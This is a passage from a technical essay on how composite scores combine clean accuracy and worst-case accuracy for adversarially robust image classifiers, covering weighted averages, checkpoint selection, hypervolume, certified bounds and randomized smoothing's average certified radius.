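| 4/255 | 88.51% | 26.78% | 0.23 to 0.50 | 84.08% to 88.51% |
| 8/255 | 84.07% | 31.29% | above 0.50 | 84.07% or less |

No choice of weight gives the network trained at 1/255 the highest score, although it is the most robust of the five for anyone who needs 92% clean accuracy. It lies about two points below the line between its neighbours, so another training run might put it above. The AutoAttack figures are also well below the 44% and 47% that two other groups measured for adversarially trained ResNet-18s at this budget.

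### Weighted averages during training

Many training methods also use a weighted average, but of losses instead of accuracies. If L_c is the loss on ordinary pictures and L_a the loss on attacked ones, they minimise

(1 − λ)L_c + λL_a

with a fixed λ between 0 and 1. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Conflict-Aware Adversarial Training*, argue that this fails to get close to the Pareto frontier of clean and attack accuracy.

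Xue and colleagues think averaging the two losses prevents training from producing the best models in the first place, whereas in the three-model example the models already existed and the score could not select one of them. Each training step uses the gradient, the direction in which changing the network's parameters changes the loss fastest. Each loss has its own gradient. In the extreme case, the two gradients are equal in length and opposite in direction, so with λ = 0.5 they cancel and training stops, even though a change could still reduce either loss on its own.

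They measure the conflict by multiplying the lengths of the two gradients by 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them, which gives zero when the gradients point the same way. They prove an upper bound on this measure that grows with the square of the attack budget. The bound alone doesn't show that the conflict grows, but it does grow in experiments they report.

Their alternative, CA-AT, adjusts the mixture at every step. If the two gradients are further apart than a chosen angle, it adds enough of the clean gradient to the adversarial one to bring the result within that angle of the clean gradient. Otherwise, it uses the clean gradient alone. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CA-AT reached 86.59% clean accuracy, compared with 82.39% for the fixed average at λ = 0.5. Under AutoPGD, one of the gradient attacks in AutoAttack, its accuracy at 8/255 was 63.01%, compared with 39.96% for the fixed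 average.

The second gain looks too good. CA-AT's accuracy under ordinary PGD falls only from 74.42% to 70.33% when the budget rises from 8/255 to 32/255, which lets the adversary shift every pixel value by an eighth of its range. So small a drop is more often a sign of a failing attack than of a robust network. It is plausible that weighted losses do badly because their gradients cancel, but these results don't establish how much better CA-AT does.

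Even perfect training wouldn't solve the problem in the three-model example. If the frontier of achievable losses has a similar dent, no value of λ puts the minimum of a weighted sum inside it.

### When the score becomes the target

A composite can also influence which version of a model gets published. Researchers usually save many versions of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Clean accuracy and attack accuracy peak at different checkpoints, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. In *Revisiting the Trade-off between Accuracy and Robustness via Weight Distribution of Filters*, Wei, Zhao and Li (2023) choose the checkpoint with the highest weighted robust accuracy at w = 0.5, then compare networks by the same score.

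Their own network, AW-Net, has a main part that classifies the picture and a "router" that judges whether someone has attacked it. The router adjusts the filters of the main part accordingly, so that ordinary and attacked pictures get different treatment. These are the results on Tiny-ImageNet under AutoAttack, with the harmonic mean added:

| Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
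|---|---|---|---|---|
| AW-Net | 63.32% | 8.61% | 35.97 | 15.2 |
| ResNet-50 | 61.08% | 10.29% | 35.69 | 17.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 47.00% | 18.64% | 32.82 | 26.7 |

AW-Net has the highest plain average of the three models but the lowest accuracy under attack. Its clean accuracy is 16 points higher than ResNet-34's, but its accuracy under attack is less than half as high. Ranking the models by harmonic mean instead of plain average reverses their order. In a linear composite, where w is the weight on accuracy under attack, AW-Net falls behind ResNet-50 once w exceeds 0.57 and behind ResNet-34 once w exceeds 0.62.

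The pattern is similar on the other two datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Of six networks, AW-Net has the highest average of clean and AutoAttack accuracy on both, but it ranks only third and fourth, respectively, in AutoAttack accuracy alone. Wei and colleagues' statement that AW-Net "can outperform" both ResNets on Tiny-ImageNet is true of the composite score but not of resistance to AutoAttack.

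None of this shows that equal weights were a bad choice. Wei and colleagues report both accuracies, so a user who prefers w = 0.8 can re-rank the published networks. But the researchers also used the composite to choose checkpoints, and that user might have preferred one they never reported.

A small difference in the rule can change which model researchers select. If the three models in the earlier example were checkpoints from one training run, they would select the (90, 40) model at w = 0.49 and the (70, 60) model at w = 0.51. At exactly 0.5 these two models tie, so a single test image could decide which one the researchers published.

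### The case for one number

A company that needs an image classifier can usually deploy only one, so somebody has to rank the candidates. If one model has higher clean accuracy and another has higher worst-case accuracy, the two separate scores don't rank them, and the person choosing has to use judgement. That judgement still implies a weight on worst-case accuracy, which is below 0.5 for anyone who picks a model with 90% clean and 40% worst-case accuracy over one with 70% and 60%. Writing the weight down doesn't make the choice any more arbitrary, and it lets colleagues object that 0.5 is too low for a system under constant attack.

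Sometimes there are also too many candidate networks for people to compare by hand. Wei and colleagues trained AW-Net for 100 epochs, or passes through the training pictures, and searching over network designs or training settings multiplies the number of candidates. A program that chooses among thousands of checkpoints needs a rule that always selects one.

With two columns, authors can also claim progress on whichever one improved. Using the same three models, one paper could present (80, 48) as an advance on (90, 40) because it is eight points more robust. A second could present (70, 60) as an advance on (80, 48) because it is another 12 points more robust. A third could present (90, 40) as an advance on (70, 60) because it is 20 points more accurate on ordinary pictures. After three claimed improvements, the field would be back at the first model. This can't happen with a fixed score,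 because each new model would have to score higher than all the earlier ones.

Chance makes the problem worse. Suppose a new method is no better than the old one, and luck alone decides which scores higher on clean accuracy and which on worst-case accuracy. If the two results are independent, the new method will lead on at least one of them three times out of four. On a score fixed in advance, it will lead only half the time. Most papers report several attacks and several datasets, which gives authors even more chances to find a result where their method leads.

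### Fixing the weights and publishing the components

Researchers can address the objections by fixing w before they see any results and publishing C and R alongside the score. This answers the original argument, since users who disagree with the weight can compute their own ranking.

Fixing w in advance keeps authors from choosing a weight that suits their results or claiming success on whichever column improved. In the table of five ResNet-18 networks, someone free to choose w afterwards could put any of four networks first. Publishing the components as well lets users weigh them according to their own attack rates and costs, which the authors can't know, instead of having to accept the authors' preferences.

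But fixing w leaves other choices open. On CIFAR-10, with the same weights, AW-Net leads the next-best network by 9.04 points when Wei and colleagues compute the composite with the weak FGSM attack, and by 0.43 points when they use AutoAttack. Any advance commitment therefore has to cover the attack, the budget and the dataset as well as w.

It also leaves the problem of the unreported checkpoints. Authors could address this by publishing several versions of a model instead of one. Xue and colleagues do something similar when they compare training methods. They train with several values of λ, from 0 to 1, and several settings of their own method, then plot clean accuracy against attack accuracy for all of them. Readers can then see whether one method is better across the whole range or only at a particular balance between the two accuracies.

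### An ordinary baseline or a minimum accuracy

Bunzel proposes instead reporting both clean and worst-case accuracy, along with the clean accuracy of an ordinary model. Suppose a robust model has 84% clean accuracy. If an ordinary model would get 86%, losing two points may be an acceptable "insurance premium". If it would get 94%, losing ten points may make the robust model unusable. The robust model's two published accuracies are the same in both cases, so a buyer can't tell which applies without the ordinary model's accuracy.

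The baseline can also reveal a poor trade-off. One CIFAR-10 model on the RobustBench leaderboard has a clean accuracy of 44.73%, which is 54.77 points below that of the best ordinary model. Its robust accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy, so it has lost more accuracy on clean images than it can have under attack.

This information helps someone decide whether to use a robust model at all, but not which one, because subtracting the same reference from two robust models' scores leaves the difference between them unchanged.

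Setting a minimum clean accuracy does determine which model to choose. As the table of ResNet-18 networks shows, this rule can select any model on the frontier, including the one that no linear weight could select. It suits users who have a real threshold, such as an error rate specified in a contract.

If the minimum clean accuracy isn't based on a real requirement, a small change to it can arbitrarily change which model the rule selects. With a minimum of 88%, the rule selects the ResNet-18 trained at 4/255, which has 26.78% AutoAttack accuracy. Raising the minimum to 89% excludes that network by half a point, and the next choice has only 17.95%. The rule also gives no credit for clean accuracy above the minimum. With a minimum of 75%, a model with 76% clean and 49% worst-case accuracy would beat one with 95% and 48%, which few users would want. A minimum therefore needs as much justification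 as a weight, and the user should check whether moving it by a point or two changes the choice.

### Accuracy at every attack size

So far the adversary's budget has been fixed. C and R are two points on the curve of accuracy against attack size, with C at size zero and R at the chosen limit. *Towards One-for-All Robustness* reports more points on this curve for the same five ResNet-18 networks, this time under a 20-step PGD attack. The last two columns reduce each curve to one number. The first is the paper's plain average of the five accuracies. The second, calculated here from those accuracies, is the average height of the curve from 0 to 8/255, with straight lines between the measured points.

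| Training budget | 0 | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Average of the five | Average height |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 | 32.41 | 14.9 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 | 65.64 | 55.3 |
| 2/255 | 91.11 | 85.81 | 79.28 | 61.39 | 28.68 | 69.25 | 61.5 |
| 4/255 | 88.51 | 83.92 | 78.61 | 65.51 | 36.57 | 70.62 | 64.5 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 | 69.79 | 64.9 |

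The network trained at 2/255 is more accurate than the one trained at 8/255 against small alterations and less accurate against large ones. Their plain averages differ by only about half a point, although they are 7 points apart on unaltered pictures and 14 points apart at 8/255. The first network is the better choice for someone who expects attacks of up to 2/255, and the second for someone who expects attacks of 8/255.

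Which network is best also depends on the summary used. The network trained at 4/255 has the highest plain average, which gives small alterations most of the weight because three of the five attack sizes are 2/255 or less. The average height weights the whole range evenly, and on that measure the network trained at 8/255 is narrowly best. Anyone who averages over attack sizes is choosing weights, even if they only seem to be choosing which sizes to test.

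The paper uses the plain average to promote its own Threat Conditional Network (TCN). With the ResNet-18 design, TCN averages 74.66, about four points more than any network in the table. But TCN takes the attack size as an input, and the researchers got this figure by giving it the correct size every time. When they always give it 8/255, the average is 73.14. A real defender rarely knows the size of an attack, and the paper leaves that problem to future work.

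The lead also depends on PGD. The paper states that TCN matches or beats the best of the specialised networks at every budget under all three attacks tested, but its AutoAttack results contradict this. With ResNet-18 at 8/255, TCN gets 25.28%, compared with 31.29% for the network trained at that budget. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, TCN's AutoAttack average over the five perturbation sizes is 66.8, while plain adversarial training at 4/255 averages 69.9. Checking the claim required the full table of accuracies, not just an average.

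### The adversarial hypervolume

Guo, Gong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Frontier*, also think that one attack size is too few, but they want a single number at the end. Their measure, the adversarial hypervolume, replaces accuracy with confidence. For each picture, they take the probability that the model gives the correct label and subtract the highest probability it gives any other label. This difference is the margin, and it counts as zero if the model is wrong. The calculation has three steps:

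1. Divide the range of attack sizes, from zero to the limit, into ten equal intervals.
2. At the end of each interval, use an attack to find the alteration of that size that gives the smallest margin.
3. Average the ten margins, then average the results over all test pictures.

For example, with four intervals and margins of 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0, a picture would contribute their average, 0.425. The result approximates the area under the curve of smallest margin against attack size, with the attack-size limit scaled to 1. It is slightly too low because each interval is given the margin at its far end, where the margin is smallest. Guo and colleagues prove that the error shrinks at least in proportion to the number of intervals, as long as the margin doesn't change too abruptly with attack size.

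They propose hypervolume for choosing between models with similar attack accuracy. Under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, two of the ResNet-18 networks they tested on CIFAR-10 have attack accuracies of 76.28% and 76.34%, but hypervolumes of 0.725 and 0.589. They conclude that the first is more robust over the whole range of attack sizes.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because a model can be right without being confident. Suppose two models classify every picture correctly at every attack size, one with a margin of 0.9 throughout and the other with a margin of 0.4. Both have C = R = 100%, but their hypervolumes are 0.9 and 0.4. The same effect shows up among their ℓ∞ results at 8/255:

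| Network | Clean accuracy | Attack accuracy | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.061 |
| WideResNet-28-10, robust training | 92.44% | 72.35% | 0.429 |
| WideResNet-34-10, robust training | 86.68% | 61.77% | 0.499 |
| ResNet-18, Guo and colleagues' training | 90.15% | 54.70% | 0.462 |
| The same, without synthetic training pictures | 86.60% | 40.84% | 0.563 |

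The hypervolume separates the undefended network from the others, but it is almost useless as a guide to accuracy among the four robust networks. The robust WideResNet-28-10 dominates the other three but has the lowest hypervolume. When Guo and colleagues removed the synthetic images from their own training, clean accuracy fell by 3.6 points and attack accuracy by 13.9, but the hypervolume rose from 0.462 to 0.563. They attribute this to overconfidence and conclude that an evaluation needs both attack accuracy and hypervolume.

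A developer could raise a model's hypervolume without improving the model. Classifiers compute a raw score for each label and convert the scores to probabilities. Multiplying all the raw scores by the same large number keeps the labels in the same order, so the model's answers don't change, but the margin of every correct answer moves towards 1. The hypervolume then approaches the average accuracy over the ten attack sizes. Researchers could report that average instead. It would be consistent with dominance and unaffected by confidence, although it would still depend on the largest attack size they chose to include.

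## Attack-based and certified estimates of the worst case

Researchers can only bracket worst-case accuracy R, with attacks giving the ceiling and proofs the floor:

certified accuracy ≤ R ≤ attack accuracy

An attack can show that a model is not robust on an image by finding an allowed change that fools it, while a proof can show that the model is robust on that image by ruling out every such change. Some images stay undecided because the attack finds nothing and the attempted proof fails. One of the networks below has a certified accuracy of 65.20% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 68.38%. Out of 10,000 test images, it provably classifies 6,520 correctly under every allowed change, it misclassifies 3,162 either unaltered or after an attack, and the other 318 are undecided.

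The inequality holds only when both figures come from the same images and the same threat model. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) gives one Tiny-ImageNet network a certified accuracy of 32.6% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.30%. The certified figure is higher because it covers only the first 500 test images.

### How a weak attack flatters a model

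An attack can miss an alteration that would cause an error, so attack accuracy can fall but not rise as researchers try more attacks on the same model.

Some defences make the search fail without making the model robust. Suppose a network rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before classifying the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the gradient of the error is zero and PGD has no direction to move in. The attack leaves the picture unchanged, and attack accuracy equals clean accuracy. But a change within the usual budget of 0.031 can still alter the rounded value. For example, raising a pixel from 0.54 to 0.56 moves its rounded value from 0.5 to 0.6. An adversary who calculates the gradient as if the rounding weren't there gets a useful direction again.

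Researchers call this gradient obfuscation. Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, recall that stronger attacks later broke several early defences that relied on it. Brau and colleagues describe a common pattern in which a defence works against known attacks until someone finds a stronger attack or tunes an old one better.

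If a better attack lowers a model's measured worst-case accuracy by one point, a linear composite with robustness weight w falls by w points. The drop can differ a lot between models, as it did for FAT and TRADES when AutoAttack replaced C&W. A composite based on attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true score, and the gap between the two varies from model to model.

### Bounds propagated through the network

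Interval bound propagation (IBP) is the simplest way to prove that no allowed alteration to a picture can change the network's answer. It takes the range of values each pixel could have after an allowed alteration and works out a range for every number the network calculates. The proof succeeds if the lowest score in the correct label's range is above the highest score in every other label's range.

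An example is a small network with two inputs, x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.2, and a perturbation budget of 0.1. Its hidden layer computes a = x₁ − x₂ and b = x₁ + x₂, then applies a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The margin of the correct label over the only other label is 2a − b + 0.5.

1. The adversary can put x₁ anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.
2. So a lies between 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 and 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, and b lies between 0.6 and 1.0. Both are positive, so the ReLU changes nothing.
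3. The lowest margin is therefore 2 × 0.2 − 1.0 + 0.5 = −0.1.

IBP cannot certify the network at (0.6, 0.2) because the lowest margin it computes is negative, yet the network is robust there. In terms of the inputs, the margin is x₁ − 3x₂ + 0.5, and its true lowest value is 0.5 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0.1. IBP's bound is too low because it assumes a and b can reach their worst values together, although a is lowest when x₁ is 0.5 and b is highest when x₁ is 0.7. With a budget of 0.05, IBP gives a lowest margin of 0.2, which proves the network robust at this point.

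For a real layer that multiplies its inputs by a matrix W and adds b, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, write the same calculation in terms of the centre μ and half-width r of each range:

new centre = Wμ + b

new half-width = |W| r

where |W| is W with all its signs made positive. The ranges usually widen from layer to layer, so in a deep network the final ones can be far too wide to prove anything.

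Better verifiers keep track of how the numbers depend on one another. They also use branch-and-bound, which splits a problem wherever a ReLU could be either on or off and bounds each case separately. A complete verifier of this kind eventually gets the right answer, but in the worst case the time it takes grows exponentially with the size of the network. De Palma allowed at most 600 seconds per picture. If the verifier runs out of time, the picture doesn't count towards certified accuracy even if it is safe, so certified accuracy depends partly on the verifier and the computing budget.

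### Networks that attacks and proofs judge differently

Adversarially trained networks tend to be very hard to certify. De Palma trained such networks as "teachers", then trained "student" networks of the same design to imitate some of their internal activations while also keeping the IBP bounds tight. He calls the method CC-Dist. These are his CIFAR-10 results, with certified accuracy measured on the first 500 test pictures:

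| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | teacher | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| 2/255 | student | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
| 8/255 | teacher | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| 8/255 | student | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

At 2/255, the teacher's certified accuracy is 63 points lower than the student's, but its AutoAttack accuracy is higher. Its worst-case accuracy is probably higher too, although nobody can prove it. A certified accuracy near zero is therefore very weak evidence about R, because it may only reflect a proof method that doesn't suit the network.

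The certifiable student loses 6.7 points of clean accuracy at 2/255 and 23 points at 8/255. That may be acceptable to someone who needs a guarantee, but the teacher is probably a better choice for someone who only wants the model to withstand real attackers.

### A composite becomes an interval

Any composite that rises with R inherits the bounds on R. For the linear composite,

lowest score = (1 − w)C + w × certified accuracy

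highest score = (1 − w)C + w × attack accuracy

The width of the interval is w times the difference between attack and certified accuracy. If two models' intervals don't overlap, the model with the higher interval has the higher true score, but if they overlap, the measurements don't prove which score is higher.

Melis and colleagues' method, AD-CERT, also trains a student network from an adversarially trained teacher, but the student copies the teacher's output probabilities instead of its internal activations. They trained AD-CERT and CC-Dist networks on CIFAR-10 with the same teacher and training pipeline, and evaluated both with the same verifier. The last column gives the composite score for w = 0.5.

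| Budget | Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 68.38% | 65.20% | 72.21 to 73.80 |
| 2/255 | CC-Dist | 81.04% | 69.97% | 59.80% | 70.42 to 75.51 |
| 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.49% | 36.46% | 35.60% | 44.55 to 44.98 |
| 8/255 | CC-Dist | 54.32% | 35.69% | 34.55% | 44.44 to 45.01 |

At both budgets, AD-CERT's interval lies entirely inside CC-Dist's. AD-CERT therefore ranks first when the composite uses certified accuracy, and CC-Dist ranks first when it uses AutoAttack accuracy, but neither ranking is proved. Switching to the harmonic mean doesn't resolve this, because at 2/255 AD-CERT's interval (71.5 to 73.4) still lies inside CC-Dist's (68.8 to 75.1).

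The break-even weight also becomes less definite. CC-Dist is certain to lead when its lowest score is above AD-CERT's highest, which requires w below 0.18 at 2/255 and below 0.30 at 8/255. No weight makes AD-CERT certain to lead. Even with all the weight on robustness at 8/255, its certified accuracy of 35.60% is just below CC-Dist's AutoAttack accuracy of 35.69%.

Differences between training setups can matter as much as the width of the intervals. Melis and colleagues put AD-CERT 5.4 points ahead of CC-Dist in certified accuracy at 2/255. But De Palma's CC-Dist networks average 64.43% over six runs, compared with 59.80% in Melis and colleagues' comparison, and his figures give a composite of 73.0 to 76.1. That interval is higher than AD-CERT's at both ends, though the two still overlap. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might narrow the gap, and they identify the teacher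 as the main remaining difference from De Palma's setup. That difference probably accounts for most of the 5.4 points.

Overlapping intervals don't mean that the evidence is evenly balanced. De Palma compares CC-Dist with CC-IBP, the same method without a teacher, and at 2/255 CC-Dist is better on all three measures:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Certified | Composite, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
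| CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% | 73.0 to 76.1 |
| CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% | 71.7 to 74.4 |

CC-IBP could have the higher true score only if most of CC-Dist's undecided images were vulnerable and most of CC-IBP's were safe. That seems unlikely for two such similar networks, so CC-Dist is the more reasonable choice here, though the ranking isn't proved.

Because R can't exceed C, we can sometimes prove that one network has a higher composite than another even when nobody has run an attack. A network trained with IBP alone has a clean accuracy of 67.49% at 2/255, so its composite can't exceed 67.49 at any weight. AD-CERT's composite is at least 72.1 at w = 0.5, using the slightly different results from Melis and colleagues' main comparison. AD-CERT's composite is therefore certain to be higher at w = 0.5, and this holds until w reaches 0.83.

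It is easy to compare compos scores from different papers unfairly by accident. If one score uses AutoAttack accuracy and another uses certified accuracy, a table that lists both compares the top of one model's interval with the bottom of another's. For instance, Nurlanov and colleagues' ART score uses certified radii, so one can't compare it with a geometric mean of clean and attack accuracy.

### How much accuracy researchers can certify

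Certified accuracy depends so strongly on the threat model that no single figure is best. Melis and colleagues collect results for several methods under ℓ∞ budgets. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny-ImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD-CERT | 79.21%, 65.08% | 53.69%, 35.84% | 40.06%, 28.19% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55%, 64.60% | 55.13%, 35.52% | 43.78%, 27.88% |
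| SortNet | 67.72%, 56.94% | 54.84%, 40.39% | 25.69%, 18.18% |
| IBP alone | 67.49%, 55.99% | 48.51%, 35.28% | 26.77%, 19.82% |

On the easier MNIST digits, AD-CERT certifies 93.98% of pictures at a budget of 0.3, with a clean accuracy of 98.85%.

SortNet has the highest certified accuracy at 8/255 but trails AD-CERT by eight points at 2/255. It is a 1-Lipschitz network, which means that its outputs can't change by more than its input does. Brau and colleagues explain how this gives a certificate without any search. For changes measured by overall (ℓ2) size, the radius within which the answer can't change is at least

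(highest score − second-highest score) / (L × √2)

where L is the Lipschitz constant, the most by which the network can magnify a change. One pass through the network gives both scores, so the certificate costs almost nothing extra.

The formula also explains why an ordinary network's confidence in an answer is weak evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 picture on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but the margin falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same picture. Brau and colleagues decline to rank designs by performance because the best choice depends on memory, computing budget and the radius one wants to certify. More training data, including artificially generated pictures, improves certified accuracy, but one study they cite found that on CIFAR-10 each doubling of the training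 set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy.

These figures are far below the attack accuracies on RobustBench. At 8/255, the leading model that Bunzel lists has 93.60% clean accuracy and 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. Without a certificate, its R is only known to lie between zero and 75.28%, so its composite at w = 0.5 could be anywhere from 46.8 to 84.4. SortNet's composite lies between 47.6 and 54.8, taking its clean accuracy as the upper bound on R. The intervals overlap, so nobody has proved that the leaderboard model has the higher score.

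But its composite would be below 54.8 only if its true R were below about 16%, which would mean that AutoAttack had missed a successful alteration on 59 of every 100 test pictures. That has happened to defences that obfuscate their gradients, but it seems unlikely for a leading model tested with a standard ensemble that includes a gradient-free attack. The overlap rule requires proof, which many decisions don't need.

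Certificates can also be wrong, because the mathematics assumes exact numbers while computers round them, and because the code may contain errors. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable flaws in the published code for GloRo, a method that certifies networks through their Lipschitz constants. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, but more adversarial examples existed within that radius than the certificate allowed.

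A common shortcut for estimating the Lipschitz constant L approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and every certified radius too large. Errors like this can make the lower end of a composite interval too high, so its reliability depends on the program that calculated it.

### Randomized smoothing

Propagating bounds through very large networks takes a lot of computation. Randomized smoothing instead treats the original network, called the base model, as a black box. It builds a new classifier, the smoothed model, which makes many copies of the picture with random noise added, runs the base model on each copy and returns the most common answer.

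The noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ for each pixel value. Let p be the probability that the base model gives the winning label to a noisy copy. If p is above one half, the smoothed model's answer can't change under any alteration with an ℓ2 size below

radius = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is 0 at p = 0.5, 1.28 at p = 0.9 and 2.33 at p = 0.99. For any base model, an alteration of size r can lower Φ⁻¹(p) by at most r/σ, because the noise distributions around the original and altered pictures overlap heavily. The winning label keeps more than half of the vote as long as Φ⁻¹(p) stays above zero, so an alteration smaller than σΦ⁻¹(p) cannot change the prediction.

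Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so researchers estimate it:

1. Run the base model on some noisy copies of the picture to find the likely winner.
2. Run it on a new set of noisy copies, usually 100,000, and count how often that label comes up.
3. Calculate a value that p exceeds with 99.9% confidence.
4. Put that value into the formula if it is above one half. Otherwise, abstain.

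If σ is 0.5 and the winning label comes up on 99,000 of the 100,000 copies, the observed share of 0.99 would give a radius of 1.163. The lower confidence limit, about 0.989, gives a radius of 1.145.

Smoothed certified accuracy is a lower bound on R only with high probability. Nandi and colleagues note that each certified picture has a 0.1% chance of having a false certificate. A test set with 10,000 certified pictures could therefore contain about ten false certificates.

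The guarantee also applies only to the smoothed model. The base model may still fail on a tiny alteration, so a company that certifies the smoothed model and then deploys the base model to save time has no guarantee. Any composite must also use the smoothed model's clean accuracy, because noise makes pictures harder to recognise. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports that networks trained with plain noise on CIFAR-10 have a smoothed clean accuracy of 81.3% at σ = 0.25, 68.7% at σ = 0.5 and 51.5% at σ = 1.

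As with IBP, the certificate can be much smaller than the true safe distance. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025) examine several reasons in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*. The usual formula assumes that all the votes against the winner go to one rival, so the usual procedure abstains if the winner has 45% of the votes and the runner-up has 20%. A version that uses both shares gives a radius of 0.18 at σ = 0.5, but it has to estimate several probabilities at once, which widens the margins of error, especially with 1,000 labels. Delattre and colleagues reduce this problem by pooling unlikely labels into groups. They also derive larger radii for base models that are fairly smooth, since the usual formula has to allow for the most erratic base model possible.

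Radii from smoothing limit the overall (ℓ2) size of a change, so they aren't directly comparable with the ℓ∞ budgets in the previous tables. However, a large enough ℓ2 radius covers every change within an ℓ∞ budget. Changing each of a CIFAR-10 picture's 3,072 numbers by at most 2/255 produces a change with an ℓ2 size of at most 0.435, which a certificate with a radius of 0.5 covers. One of Sun and colleagues' smoothed models has a certified accuracy of 59.3% at this radius, which is therefore a lower bound on its accuracy at 2/255, compared with AD-CERT's 65.08%. At 8/255 the required radius is 1.74, and the highest certified accuracy Sun and colleagues report at 1.75 is 23.1%, compared with SortNet's 40.39%.

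### Average certified radius as a hidden composite

Researchers often summarise a smoothed model by its average certified radius (ACR), counting misclassified pictures as zero. Nandi and colleagues argue that ACR captures both robustness and its trade-off with accuracy, because more noise gives some pictures a larger radius but makes more of them count as zero.

That makes ACR a composite, though it has no explicit weight. ACR is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. For example, if two pictures have radii of 0.2 and 0.6, certified accuracy is 100% up to 0.2 and 50% from there to 0.6. The area is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4, which is the average radius. ACR therefore gives the same weight to every attack size, up to the largest radius that the procedure can certify. Clean accuracy is the height of the curve at radius zero and has no weight of its own.

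The formula for the radius then favours pictures that are already easy. At σ = 0.5 it gives:

| Probability p of the correct label | Radius |
|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.76 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 |

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on one picture adds 0.38 to its radius, three times the radius of a picture with p = 0.6. A training method could make that improvement on one easy picture, reduce the radius of three pictures with p = 0.6 to zero, and leave ACR no lower. Sun and colleagues show that as p approaches 1, a small increase in p can raise the radius by more than 1,000σ times that increase.

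They also prove that a useless classifier, one that always gives the same label, can have an ACR above any target M if one uses enough noisy copies. Noise never changes such a classifier's answer, so the confidence limit for p moves towards 1 as the number of copies grows. Φ⁻¹ of that limit grows without bound, and so does the radius. The label is correct for every picture in its class, so those pictures are enough to raise the average above M.

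With 100,000 copies, the largest possible radius is about 3.8σ. A constant classifier on CIFAR-10 is right on one picture in ten, so its ACR is about 0.38σ. At σ = 1, this is below the 0.534 of a network trained with plain noise, so the theorem does not immediately call published rankings into question. But the constant classifier's accuracy does not fall as σ increases, and at σ = 2.5 its ACR would be 0.95, higher than any CIFAR-10 result that Sun and colleagues report. The usual practice of comparing methods at the same σ prevents a method from ranking higher merely by using a larger σ.

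A two-label example shows a more realistic danger. One classifier always gives the same label and is right on half the inputs. The other is right on every input, with p = 0.9. Sun and colleagues calculate their ACRs at σ = 1:

| Noisy copies per input | Constant classifier | Classifier with p = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The order changes twice, although neither classifier has changed. The constant classifier stays ahead beyond 200 copies, and with 100,000 copies its ACR is about 1.9, compared with about 1.3 for the other classifier. A linear composite of clean accuracy and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 would give the constant classifier 50 and the other 100, whatever the weight.

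### Training for a high ACR

Sun and colleagues then tested whether a method could raise ACR by deliberately neglecting difficult pictures. They made three changes to ordinary noise training. After a warm-up period, they discarded every training picture on which the network's p was below a threshold. They showed the network the remaining pictures more often the larger their certified radius was. For pictures the network already got right under most noise, they searched for noise of the same size that would still cause an error.

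The resulting networks had the highest ACR of the seven methods compared on CIFAR-10 at each of three noise levels. The table shows five of the methods at σ = 0.5. SmoothAdv, Consistency and CAT-RS are earlier methods for training smoothed models. The last column is a plain average of clean accuracy and certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5.

| Training | ACR | Clean | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.5 | Plain average |
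|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 9.4% | 57.2 |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 49.9% | 19.5% | 57.6 |
| Consistency | 0.716 | 64.1% | 50.3% | 22.6% | 57.2 |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 27.1% | 56.4 |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 29.0% | 54.5 |

The method with the highest ACR has the lowest clean accuracy of all seven and the lowest plain average. At large radii, however, it certifies three times as many pictures as training with noise alone. That robustness would be valuable against an adversary who can make changes that large, but it raises the method's ACR even when the user expects only small changes.

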